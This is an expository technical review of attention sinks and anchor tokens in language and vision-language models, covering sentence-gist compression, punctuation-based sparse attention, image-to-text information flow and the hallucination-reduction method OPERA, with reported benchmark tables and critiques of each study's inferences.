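Relying on separators hurts exact recall much more than it hurts question answering over long documents. *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov, 2025) applied the SepLLM cache to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training. The model's score fell from 29.3 to 26.7 on questions about long documents and from 100 to 10 on a recall test.

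Tarasov and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, to compress each sentence into one or more new tokens placed after it. Later sentences could attend to these tokens but not to the original sentence, even if it was recent. They first trained only the new tokens' vectors, then the whole model.

| New tokens per sentence | Recall, new tokens trained | Recall, whole model trained | Long documents, whole model trained |
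|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 46 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 96 | 33.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 98 | 33.5 |

With the full text available, the model scored 100 on recall and 37.3 on long documents. One token per sentence was enough to answer most of the questions the model could answer at all, but it was useless for exact recall. Even eight tokens failed at recall until the researchers trained the whole model, so the ability to store a sentence exactly and retrieve it later came largely from training.

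The results also depended on where sentences ended. In one test with worked examples, the labels had no full stop, so the model compressed each label together with the following question. Adding a full stop after every label nearly doubled the score.

In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B to compress text into evenly spaced tokens and found a similar split between tasks. Each ratio below is the number of original tokens per compressed token.

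| Task | Full text | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with retrieved documents | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 53.1 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Exact recall | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 11.9 |

Deng and colleagues also inserted a sentence giving someone's "special" food or eight-digit number into documents. At 4 to 1 compression, the model recalled the food 90% of the time and the number 84%. At 16 to 1, both figures were 26%. Recall was worse for unexpected facts. At 8 to 1, the model recalled the number 69% of the time if it belonged to the subject of the documents, but 59% if it belonged to an unrelated "Mr. Tree". For the food, the figures were 51% and 36%.

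Copies of long strings often broke off partway. When copying a 32-digit identifier, the model got the first four digits right more than twice as often as the whole string. With full attention, accuracy hardly changed with length, because a model that has found the start of a string can continue copying from there. An earlier study, *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), reports a smaller error of the same kind, in which a model choosing from a list of categories answered "Culture" instead of "Arts & Culture".

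These failures are consistent with the result from McCoy and colleagues, who needed a separately trained network to recover sentences from full stops. A 32-digit identifier takes about 128 bits if each digit has 16 possible values. That is little for a hidden state with thousands of numbers, so storage space is probably not the main limit.

Training seems to matter more. Deng and colleagues added a second objective that rewarded the model for compressing text so that a small network could reconstruct it, and exact recall at 4-to-1 compression rose from 40.6 to 62.0. Predicting the next word gives a model little reason to preserve an arbitrary number it will rarely need again. *UniGist* (2025) identifies a related problem in models that process text in chunks: most tokens attend little to earlier chunks, so training gives the model few chances to learn to compress them.

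### Punctuation as an index

In January 2026, Qiu, Wang and colleagues, in *Punctuation-aware Hybrid Trainable Sparse Attention for Large Language Models*, used punctuation to find text instead of replacing it. Their method divides the text into blocks of 16 tokens and gives each block a single key:

block key = λ × (average of all keys) + (1 − λ) × (average of the punctuation keys)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The model compares its query with every block key, selects the K best blocks and attends to all the tokens in them. It also always attends to the start of the text and to recent tokens. If λ is 0.5 and a block contains two punctuation marks, each mark counts nine times as much as an ordinary token.

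Qiu and colleagues compared this with InfLLM v2, another method of selecting blocks. In needle-in-a-haystack tests without extra training, punctuation helped most when the model could select only one or two blocks.

| Model and text length | Blocks selected | InfLLM v2 | With punctuation keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4,000 tokens | 1 | 80.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4,000 tokens | 16 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
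| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 98.0 | 99.0 |

After training, the method averaged 28.1 on a set of long-text tasks, against 27.4 for InfLLM v2 and 27.9 for full attention. The differences are small, and the model still has access to all the text in the blocks it selects, so the experiment can't show that punctuation stores their content.

This result suggests that the keys of punctuation marks vary with the surrounding text. If all commas had the same key, giving them extra weight would make blocks harder to tell apart. So most punctuation in these models probably doesn't have the constant keys that massive activations produce. Giving the same extra weight to two random tokens per block would show whether punctuation is special here.

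### Adding delimiters without deleting text

In *Think in Sentences* (April 2026), Liu, Li and Xu kept the entire text and added a special delimiter after every sentence. They did this in prompts for existing models, and the worked examples in those prompts showed the model how to add delimiters to its own answers. One of their tests, DROP, requires reasoning about several facts in a passage.

| Model | GSM8K, before and after | DROP, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
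|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 73.9% → 81.7% | 38.1% → 50.6% | 64.4% → 70.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.5% → 78.0% | 46.4% → 53.2% | 62.9% → 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.1% → 92.0% | 58.7% → 60.4% | 86.6% → 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.0% → 95.3% | 75.1% → 79.1% | 74.0% → 74.8% |

The added delimiters received substantially more attention than ordinary punctuation. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the delimiters capture more information, but it again shows only that they attract attention. The delimiters could help by holding a summary of each sentence, by marking where it ends, or by giving the model extra steps of computation before the next sentence.

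The control experiments support a role for sentence boundaries. Placing the same number of delimiters at random helped a little, but less than placing them after sentences. Delimiters at fixed intervals worked best when placed every 32 to 64 tokens, close to the usual sentence length in these tests. Using an extra full stop or line break as the delimiter gave inconsistent results.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the same text with and without sentence delimiters. With delimiters, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.9% on GSM8K and from 48.5% to 54.3% on DROP. A third model, trained with ten "pause" tokens unrelated to sentences, scored higher on both (75.4% and 56.0%). On MMLU it scored 56.1%, below both the model with delimiters (60.1%) and ordinary fine-tuning (59.0%). Extra computation could therefore explain the gains on maths and reading comprehension, even if the delimiters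 hold no summary of the sentence.

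## How vision-language models move attention from image to text

In plain text, an anchor token and the words it might summarise are the same kind of token, so it is hard to trace which information the anchor collected from them. This is easier in vision-language models, because the details of a picture start out in the image tokens and attention has to carry them to the text.

LLaVA-1.5, the model in many of these studies, always receives the system prompt first, then 576 image tokens (one for each cell of a 24-by-24 grid), then the user's question. It then generates its answer one token at a time. Under the causal mask, image content can reach the question and the answer but never the system prompt.

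### Two measures of attention

Chen and colleagues, who developed a pruning method called FastV (and are not the SepLLM team), measured where LLaVA-1.5-7B directs its attention while answering. They collected responses to 1,000 image-text pairs and added up the attention that the output tokens gave to each part of the input. For the image tokens in one layer, the two measures are

allocation = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

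efficiency = allocation / number of image tokens

where αᵢ is the total weight that the i-th output token gives to the image, averaged over heads. Allocation describes a whole part of the input, and efficiency describes an average token in it.

Image tokens made up 64% of the input on average. In the first two layers, an average image token received 50% as much attention as an average system-prompt token. After the second layer, it received only 0.21% as much, and the system prompt received 85% of all attention.

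LLaVA-1.5's system prompt has about 35 tokens. If they share 85% of the attention, each gets 2.4% on average, while an image token gets 0.005% and all 576 together get about 3%.

However, the image tokens' share of attention may have fallen without any drop in their scores. If an image token's weight is set to 1, the 35 system-prompt tokens have a weight of 2 each in the first two layers, or 70 in total, and a total of about 16,500 in the deeper layers. A single system-prompt token could account for almost all of this increase. If its score rose by 9, its weight would grow about 8,100 times, from 2 to 16,200, and the softmax would shrink every other token's share.

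The timing also points to such a token. Wang, Yang and Zhou (2025) found in *MINT* that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, most attention goes to the image in the first layer and to the question in the second, and the sink in the system prompt appears suddenly in the third. LLaVA-1.5's language model derives from Llama-2, whose 7B version develops massive activations at the first token in the second layer's output, whatever the text. We would therefore expect attention to the image to collapse at this depth even if no token had gathered information from the image. The attention weights alone can't establish *MINT*'s conclusion that the model largely finishes understanding the image in two layers.

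### Pruning half of the image

FastV ranks the image tokens at a chosen layer by the average attention they receive and deletes the lowest-ranked ones from all later layers. It needs no retraining. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with deletion after layer 2. The first two columns measure agreement with human captions, and the last two measure accuracy on questions about images.

| Image tokens deleted | Nocaps captions | Flickr30k captions | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
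|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7% | 34.8% |
| 50% | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0% | 34.4% |
| 75% | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5% | 34.8% |
| 90% | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1% | 35.0% |

Deleting half of the image tokens cut the computation by about 45% and barely changed the results, but this doesn't show that the deleted content had moved elsewhere. If anchors had absorbed the image by layer 2, deleting 90% of the image tokens should also have been harmless, but the captions became much worse. MMMU, an exam with pictures, doesn't help test this because its score hardly changed at any setting.

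Redundancy within the image is a simpler explanation. When Chen and colleagues deleted a random half of the image tokens in a retrained copy of the model, the Nocaps score fell only from 100.3 to 99.5. Using the attention ranking to choose which tokens to delete gave 100.1. Neighbouring patches often show the same thing, so a random half can retain most of the content.

Deleting the first half of the system prompt lowered the Nocaps score to 17.5, and the model gave no valid answers on A-OKVQA or MMMU. Chen and colleagues connect this with the collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw when the first tokens, including the main sink, were removed from the cache.

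### What the system prompt cannot hold

The strongest attention stripes that Chen and colleagues report are in the system prompt, which comes before the image. The tokens there have the same hidden states whatever the image shows, so they attract attention without having aggregated anything from it. This counts against their idea that anchor tokens had absorbed the image.

A later interpretation has the same problem. *LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 80% of attention in the deeper layers goes to "instruction" tokens, which it describes as having already absorbed the visual data. But it counts both the system prompt before the image and the question after it as instruction. Only the question could have absorbed anything from the image, and Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that most of this attention goes to the system prompt.

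The explanation could still be right for the question and answer tokens, which also receive some attention in deep layers. Researchers have tested whether these tokens hold image content by blocking connections between the image and the text.

### Blocking the path from image to question

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) asked four LLaVA models six types of question, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal. They used questions that most of the models had answered correctly. They blocked attention between two groups of tokens in a window of nine layers and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

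| Blocked attention | Centre of the window | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| From question to image | Layers 0 to 4 | About 60% on average |
| From question to image | Around layer 10 | About 21% on four question types, less on two |
| From final position to question | Middle layers | Up to about 30% on the door type |
| From final position to image | Any | Little on most types |

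So image content moves first to the question tokens, and from them to the position that produces the answer. This matches the two-step route in the anchor-token account, with the question in place of the system prompt. The early drop came mainly from patches that did not show the objects in the question, and the later drop mainly from patches that did. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model first transfers a general impression of the image and then the relevant details. The second transfer happens well after layer 2, though the wide window makes the exact layers uncertain.

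Results for longer answers are more mixed. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, had InternVL2-76B describe about 80 photographs. They used GPT-4 to list the objects in each description and compared the lists with those from the unmodified model's descriptions. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 when two lists are identical, but GPT-4 identified objects inconsistently, which limited the score to about 0.8 in practice.

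When the generated tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, F1 was 0.4. The model could still use whatever the tokens of the request "describe the image" had taken from the image. In one photograph, it recognised a pigeon but missed the bagel under it and a plastic spoon nearby. When the request tokens could not attend to the image but the generated tokens could, F1 fell to zero.

That zero may show only that the request tokens must register that an image is present before the model will attempt a description, not that they hold an essential summary of it. Registering an image requires much less information than summarising it. In the published examples, the model apologised instead of describing the wrong objects, and in one case it said that it had no access to an image.

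A second experiment measured how much information about the image the request tokens hold. Kaduri and colleagues ran the model on "describe the image", kept only some of the tokens from that run, and then asked new yes/no questions about the image. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test | Whole image | Request tokens only | Request and top 5% of image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | 98.3% | 56.7% | 91.7% |
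| Number of objects | 81.7% | 46.7% | 85.0% |
| Colour | 86.7% | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| Type of scene | 83.5% | 73.5% | 83.0% |
| Artworks | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.7% |
| Average of ten tests | 84.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% |

The request tokens hold only coarse information about the image, enough to distinguish kinds of scene but not to count objects or name colours. The model gets these details directly from the image tokens, mostly in the middle layers. When Kaduri and colleagues allowed attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, F1 stayed between 0.75 and 0.81. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the transfer happened between layers 4 and 20. A model may therefore still be using the image in deep layers even when its average attention to the image there is low.

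### A conflicting result from ten models

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about the question tokens. They tested ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families on one task, naming the main object in a photograph.

Disabling one head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases, probably because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore disabled many random combinations of heads and fitted a linear model:

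predicted score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Here xₖ is 1 if head k could use the image and 0 if not, and θₖ estimates how much that head contributes to the score of the correct answer. In every model tested, the linear model explained at least 77% of the variation on average. The important heads were generally in the middle and later layers. A head's importance was only weakly related to how much attention it gave to the image. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing.

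Kim and colleagues then kept only the most important heads and blocked image information from one text token at a time. Blocking it from the question tokens had no significant effect. The image information went to the word "assistant", which introduces the model's reply, and to the colon after it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letting image information reach only the colon and parts of that word preserved 97.7% of the score the model had with only the most important heads.

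The colon is the last token of the prompt, so its role in this test doesn't make it an anchor. The word "assistant" is a better candidate because it comes before the colon and carries no image information of its own.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Kim and colleagues replaced the image's keys and values with averages, while the two earlier studies removed the connections. The averages still indicate that there is a picture, so they don't prompt the model to apologise. Bakalova and colleagues raised a similar concern about blocking connections in few-shot prompts.

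The tasks also differed. Kim and colleagues asked the same question about every photograph, so the model could pass the question's meaning to the end of the prompt and look up the object from there. A question about what a door is made of may have to be combined with the image earlier. Their test also left out the less important heads, any of which could have carried image content to the question tokens. The test is strong evidence against the claim that image content always travels through the question tokens, but not against that route in other tasks.

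### Removing every image token

*LLaVA-Mini* tested more directly whether the text tokens had taken in the image's information, by removing all the image tokens from different layers of LLaVA-1.5. Removing them from the earliest layers destroyed the model's ability to answer questions about images, while removing them from late layers had little effect.

How early a model can discard image tokens depends on the kind of answer it has to give. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) deleted all image tokens after a chosen layer in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models. Fairly early deletion did little harm to one-token multiple-choice answers. It made captions much worse, and they approached their original quality only when the image tokens were kept into the later layers. As the deletion point moved to later layers, LLaVA recovered most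 and InternVL least.

A one-word answer may need only one fact from the image, which a few text tokens can hold. A caption needs new facts throughout, and the tokens before it were not computed to hold each of them. This agrees with the results for compressed text, where a short summary was often enough to answer a question but not to reproduce names and numbers.

Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the image tokens' hidden states at one layer with those from an earlier layer, leaving the text tokens unchanged. The resulting captions had almost the same meaning, even when the two layers were far apart. The same replacement in the text tokens changed the captions more as the gap between layers widened. The image tokens seem to hold stable information that the text tokens can draw on at many layers, and most of the later processing happens in the text tokens.

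### Attention sinks inside the image

Even when text tokens attend to the image, much of that attention can go to patches unrelated to the words. In *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the same few irrelevant patches whether the current word was "knife" or "cup". Such patches, called visual attention sinks, are often in the background, according to Su and colleagues.

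The hidden states of these patches had massive activations in the same coordinates as the beginning token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are coordinates 1,415 and 2,533, which it inherits from Llama-2. Kang and colleagues identified visual sinks by the ratio

φ(x) = largest |x_d| among the sink coordinates / √(mean of all squared coordinates)

and called an image token a sink if φ was at least 20. Masking these tokens made no significant difference to the model's responses. At least in this model, the attention they receive is a poor guide to how much they contribute.

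The causal mask prevents later words from changing which image patches have massive activations, so the same patches stand out throughout the question and the answer.

In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) looked for such activations in 25 vision-language models, using 300 photographs. They showed that the threshold of 20 does not work well elsewhere. In 21 of the 25 models, it selected at least 83% of all image tokens. In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, φ reaches 20 once a single coordinate accounts for about a tenth of the squared length.

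They used the original definition of massive activations from Sun, Chen and colleagues instead. They also excluded tokens whose values in those coordinates were already very large when they entered the language model. With these criteria, ten models had massive activations in the image, on 1.7% to 100% of the photographs depending on the model, and fifteen had none. In nine of the ten, a strong attention sink appeared in about 97% of the runs with such an activation and in under 1% of the runs without one. None of the ten is a LLaVA model, so their explanation may not cover the sinks that Kang and colleagues described.

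In these models, a feed-forward network produces the large values when an image token's hidden state points in a particular direction, much as it does for the first text token, but usually in a later block. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text token develops its large value at block 6 and the image token at block 16.

An image token in the middle of a picture can attend to many others, but Ngnawé and colleagues found that the sink at the start of the text keeps a future image sink from mixing with them. In nine of the ten models, the future image sink gives the text sink between 51% and 79% of its attention, so it takes in little from the rest of the picture. In most of the models, blocking this attention prevented the activation on at least 75% of images. The attention moved to other image tokens with longer value vectors, which overwrote the state that would have triggered the activation. The image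 token thus becomes a sink because it has aggregated little, the opposite of what the anchor-token account predicts.

Its location is partly predictable before the language model starts. For each image token x, the researchers calculated

shared part = x · m / ‖m‖

where m is the average of all the other image tokens. Suppose m is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A token (3, 4) has a shared part of 5, and a token (1, 0) has a shared part of 0.6. Tokens that later developed massive activations were usually among the tenth with the lowest values, on 43% to 97% of the relevant images in nine of the models. Being in the background added little to this prediction. In one photograph with two patches of sky, the hidden state of one could be decoded as "sky", while that of the other gave only a repetitive pattern, and the second became the sink.

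These sinks are also unstable. Changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 could create or remove them in nine of the ten models, while the answers to yes/no questions stayed the same in at least 93% of attempts. When Ngnawé and colleagues removed the triggering direction from the network's input, massive activations became rarer or disappeared. In eight models, 1,599 of 1,600 yes/no answers did not change. In the other two, Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B, only 53% and 13% of captions stayed the same, compared with 88% and 63% after removing a random direction. The sinks, or something else that depends on the same direction, may therefore affect what these two models write.

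### Delimiters between images

Prompts with several images contain another kind of sink. Many models mark the start and end of each image with delimiter tokens. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding Through Delimiter Token Scaling* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that these tokens attract attention mainly from the tokens of their own image. On an attention map, each delimiter produces a short vertical stripe that ends where the next image begins, unlike the beginning token's stripe, which runs through the whole input.

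The causal mask lets an image's tokens attend to the marker before the image but not to the one after it. That earlier marker therefore can't contain a summary of the image, although it could hold information about previous images. Lee and colleagues suggest that it works as a tag. All the tokens of an image receive nearly the same vector from their marker, which sets them apart from the tokens of other images. For tokens in the third image of one prompt, the contribution from the third marker was about 15 times that from the second and 30 times that from the first. This tagging resembles the "catch, tag, release" account of sinks in text.

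The model depends on these particular delimiters. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and replacing them with other special tokens lowered it by a similar amount. If the delimiters were sinks that only absorbed surplus attention, replacing them should have done less harm, though some of the drop may have occurred because the model had never seen images marked this way.

Even with delimiters, tokens still attend to other images, and models sometimes mix up the images' contents. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the delimiters' hidden states by a constant λ greater than 1. They report longer value vectors, so the scaling must take effect after normalisation, which would otherwise remove the change in length and leave the layer's keys and values the same. A delimiter's key is then also multiplied by λ, which raises positive attention scores and lowers negative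 ones. With λ = 1.2, a score of 3 becomes 3.6 and −1 becomes −1.2. Tokens that already attended to their own delimiter would attend to it even more.

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scaling roughly halved the attention from the third image to the first two and left attention within the third image almost unchanged. Attention from text to images fell by about 10%. The table shows accuracy before and after scaling on three sets of questions about several images.

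| Model | Mantis | MuirBench | MIRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.9% → 63.1% | 37.3% → 42.4% | 56.5% → 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.7% → 69.1% | 45.2% → 48.2% | 63.6% → 63.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.3% → 69.1% | 36.9% → 36.9% | 52.3% → 52.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.2% → 64.1% | 35.0% → 35.4% | 47.9% → 48.2% |

Across nine models and four benchmarks, scaling improved 33 of 36 results, though many gains were below one percentage point. The delimiters can help this way without storing anything about their images. To test whether they also pass on content, one could replace the value vector of the third image's start marker with one from a prompt that has different first and second images. If the model's answers about the third image stayed the same, the marker would be working only as a tag.

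## Anchor tokens and hallucination in image descriptions

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, more often towards the end of a long description. Huang and colleagues trace many of these hallucinations to the full stops and quotation marks the model has already generated. In their account, each one becomes a summary token. For example, after the model writes a sentence about a road, the full stop holds the gist, and the model relies on it more than on the image when writing the next sentence. One token can't hold everything in a picture, so visual detail is lost from one summary token to the next. The model then adds things that usually go with the topic, such as cars on the road.

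Besides aggregation and attraction, this hypothesis claims that relying on the summary causes the error. Patching experiments have shown that commas can hold context a model later uses, but those experiments tested sentiment in plain text.

### Where hallucinations begin

Huang and colleagues found that hallucinated passages often began within ten tokens of a token with a vertical stripe. They also cut long descriptions of 5,000 photographs at the summary tokens, scored the pieces separately, and found more hallucination in pieces that came after more summary tokens.

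Their measure, CHAIR, compares the objects in a description with human labels for 80 kinds of object. It has two versions:

CHAIR-I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = descriptions with a hallucinated object / all descriptions

(Huang and colleagues swap the two formulas, but their figures fit the usual definitions.) CHAIR-S depends heavily on description length. If each object has a 5% chance of being wrong, a description with five objects has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with fifteen has a 54% chance.

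Shukla and Kira (2026), in *SAGE*, report an even closer association, with 88.4% of hallucination errors coming within five tokens of a sink token. However, they took their sink tokens from a fixed list of punctuation marks and conjunctions, including "and" and "or", without measuring how much attention each one received. These tokens are common in any description. In one description of a surfer that Huang and colleagues published, 48 of the 70 ordinary words after the first sentence (69%) come within five words of an item on that list, which makes the 88.4% figure less striking. One description can't establish the base rate, but neither paper reports it.

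The second observation has a different problem. The fifth piece of a description follows four summary tokens, but it is also further from the image and has more text before it, so any of these could explain the errors.

### Other reasons why later text goes wrong

Many models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on that position. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) points out that this lowers the upper limit on the attention score as two tokens move apart. Each new word is further from the image, so attention to the image could decline even in a description without any full stops. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) links this decline to hallucination. *NoLan* (2026) compared a model's predictions with and without the image and found that they generally became more similar later in the response, though not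 in every sample.

Distance isn't the whole explanation either. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped photographs to about a third of their area, and hallucinations came earlier in the response. The same happened when they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. They suggest that the model runs out of objects it can recognise but carries on writing. The cropping result is better evidence for this, because the added sentences contain full stops and their effect therefore also fits the summary-token hypothesis. However, they measured position as a fraction of the response's length, so a change in length could also shift the result.

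Zheng and colleagues also used five different prompts for each image. Only about 30% of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in just one of the five responses. If the summary tokens in a particular text caused most hallucinations, we might expect the hallucinated objects to vary more between responses.

The hypothesis also assumes that a model hallucinates because it pays too little attention to the image. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B with 5,000 photographs. On average, real objects received more image attention than hallucinated ones, as earlier researchers had found. But when Zohrabi and colleagues compared words at the same position in the description, hallucinated objects received at least as much image attention as real ones at most positions. The made-up numbers below show how both can be true.

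| Position in description | Real objects found here | Their image attention | Hallucinated objects found here | Their image attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 0.30 | 20% | 0.32 |
| Late | 20% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.12 |
| Overall average | | 0.26 | | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects have the higher figure in both rows but the lower average because most of them appear late in the description, when attention to the image is low for every word. Words also attend more to the image when they mention an object for the first time. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

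*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) likewise found no systematic difference between real and hallucinated objects in the layers where object words attend most to the image, and concluded that hallucination isn't caused by too little visual attention. The model could still be attending to the wrong part of the image. Zheng and colleagues found scattered attention for hallucinated objects, while *Same Attention, Different Truths* found attention focused on specific regions for both real and hallucinated objects.

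None of these studies compared text at the same position after different numbers of summary tokens. That comparison would separate the effect of summary tokens from the effect of distance, though texts with many full stops could still differ in writing style from texts with few.

### How OPERA scores a column

Huang and colleagues built their method, OPERA, on beam search. Ordinary beam search maintains several partial descriptions at once (five here), extends each with its most likely next tokens, and keeps the highest-scoring extensions. OPERA lowers the score of an extension if its attention map contains a strong column.

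To find one, it takes a window of the most recent generated tokens and looks only at the attention among them. The image and the prompt are outside the window. For each pair of tokens it uses the highest weight from any head, rescales the weights, and multiplies them by 50 because most are very small. It then multiplies together all the weights in each column, from the token's own row down to the newest row. The largest product is the penalty:

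φ = max over columns c of (σA₍c,c₎ × σA₍c+1,c₎ × … × σA₍n,c₎)

Here A₍ᵢ,c₎ is the attention weight from token i to token c, n is the newest token and σ is the factor of 50. In the invented example below, the model has written a full stop and "A red", and "car" is a candidate for the next word. The weights in the example already include σ.

| Attending token | Full stop | A | red | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
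| Full stop | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| red | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – |
| car | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Column product | 3.0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The full stop has the largest product, so the penalty for "car" is 3.0. Suppose the alternative, "bench", would give weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0 in the last row. The full stop's product would still be the largest, at 1.5, so the penalty for "bench" would be 1.5. OPERA subtracts each penalty from the model's score for that word. If "car" started at 10 and "bench" at 9, they end at 7.0 and 7.5, so "bench" now has the higher score.

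A product favors columns with consistently high weights more than a sum does, because one very small weight can bring a whole column's score close to zero. The product is also sensitive to scale. Ten weights of 1.5 multiply to 58, while ten weights of 0.8 multiply to 0.11, so the scaling factor of 50 largely determines which columns score high.

A stripe becomes visible only after several tokens have attended to the same place, and by then every candidate may contain the hallucination. OPERA therefore also has a rollback. It records which column had the largest product at each recent step. If the same column appears at least 15 times, OPERA returns to that token and chooses a different next word. After five returns to the same place, it goes back one token further.

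OPERA uses attention to choose between words but never changes the model's attention. It also doesn't check whether the token at the top of the column is a full stop, whether that token holds a summary, or how much attention the image receives.

### What OPERA achieved

Huang and colleagues tested four models on 500 photographs. The table shows CHAIR-S scores, where lower is better, for descriptions of up to 512 and up to 64 tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token.

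| Model | Greedy, 512 | Beam search, 512 | OPERA, 512 | Beam search, 64 | OPERA, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 55.6 | 46.4 | 21.4 | 16.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 26.2 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 44.6 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| Shikra | 55.8 | 50.4 | 36.2 | 20.2 | 14.2 |

OPERA did best in every row, and Shikra improved the most. For LLaVA-1.5, OPERA's advantage over greedy decoding in long descriptions was only 0.4 points. With 500 images, the standard error of a score near 45 is about two points, and changing OPERA's settings one at a time gave LLaVA-1.5 scores from 41.2 to 49.0.

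If hallucinations build up with each summary token, OPERA should reduce them most in long descriptions. The absolute reduction was larger in long descriptions for three of the four models, but the percentage reduction relative to beam search was larger in short descriptions, also for three of the four. LLaVA-1.5's score fell by 24% at 64 tokens and by 9% at 512.

The penalty accounted for most of the drop in Shikra's score, lowering it from 50.4 to 41.8 on its own. Adding the rollback lowered it to 36.2. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, the gains over beam search were half a point or less for three of the models and three points for MiniGPT-4. Huang and colleagues expected small gains on POPE because its answers are too short for summary tokens to form.

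OPERA's descriptions were also slightly shorter, which by itself lowers CHAIR-S. When GPT-4 judged the descriptions, the share of hallucinated sentences was about 30% lower than with greedy decoding. But since errors cluster near the end of a description, cutting the end would also reduce that share.

### Token propagation probability

Tang and colleagues looked for the cause in the query and key matrices. Their measure, the token propagation probability, is the chance that a token contributes anything at all to an attention output. They calculated it by replacing the softmax with straight lines. Their expansion gives token i in a text of T tokens a value of

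zᵢ = (1 + sᵢ − s̄) / T

where sᵢ is the token's attention score and s̄ is the average score. The token counts as active if zᵢ is between 0 and 1. With four tokens scoring 2, 1, 0 and −3, the average is 0 and the values are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5, so the first three are active. The real softmax gives weights of 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.004.

The approximation works reasonably well for moderate scores but fails for a strong attention sink, a token that scores far above the rest. If one of 600 tokens scores 9 and the rest score 0, the softmax gives it 93% of the attention, while the straight-line approximation gives it 1.7%. The propagation probability also counts a token as active whether it receives a tiny share of the attention or nearly all of it.

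Tang and colleagues next assumed that the tokens are independent random vectors from a single Gaussian distribution, that the combined query-key matrix is symmetric, and that this matrix doesn't depend on the tokens. The quantity that decides whether token i is active then has approximately

mean = (i/T − 1/2) × tr(W)/√d

variance = (2i²/T² + 7/12) × tr(W²)/d

where W is the query-key matrix multiplied by the covariance of the tokens, d is the vector length, tr(W) is the sum of W's eigenvalues and tr(W²) is the sum of their squares. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along certain directions. The sets 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, −3, 2, 1 both add up to 4, but their squares add up to 4 and 30. In the theory, propagation concentrates on a few positions when the eigenvalues cluster around a non-zero value, as in the first set. It becomes even across positions when they average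 zero.

Tang and colleagues argue from this that a small spread of eigenvalues lets anchor tokens propagate to a useful degree, while a "polarized" spread makes them propagate too much, so the model neglects the image. If "polarized" means large, this conflicts with their own derivation, in which a very large spread reduces every token's propagation probability to zero.

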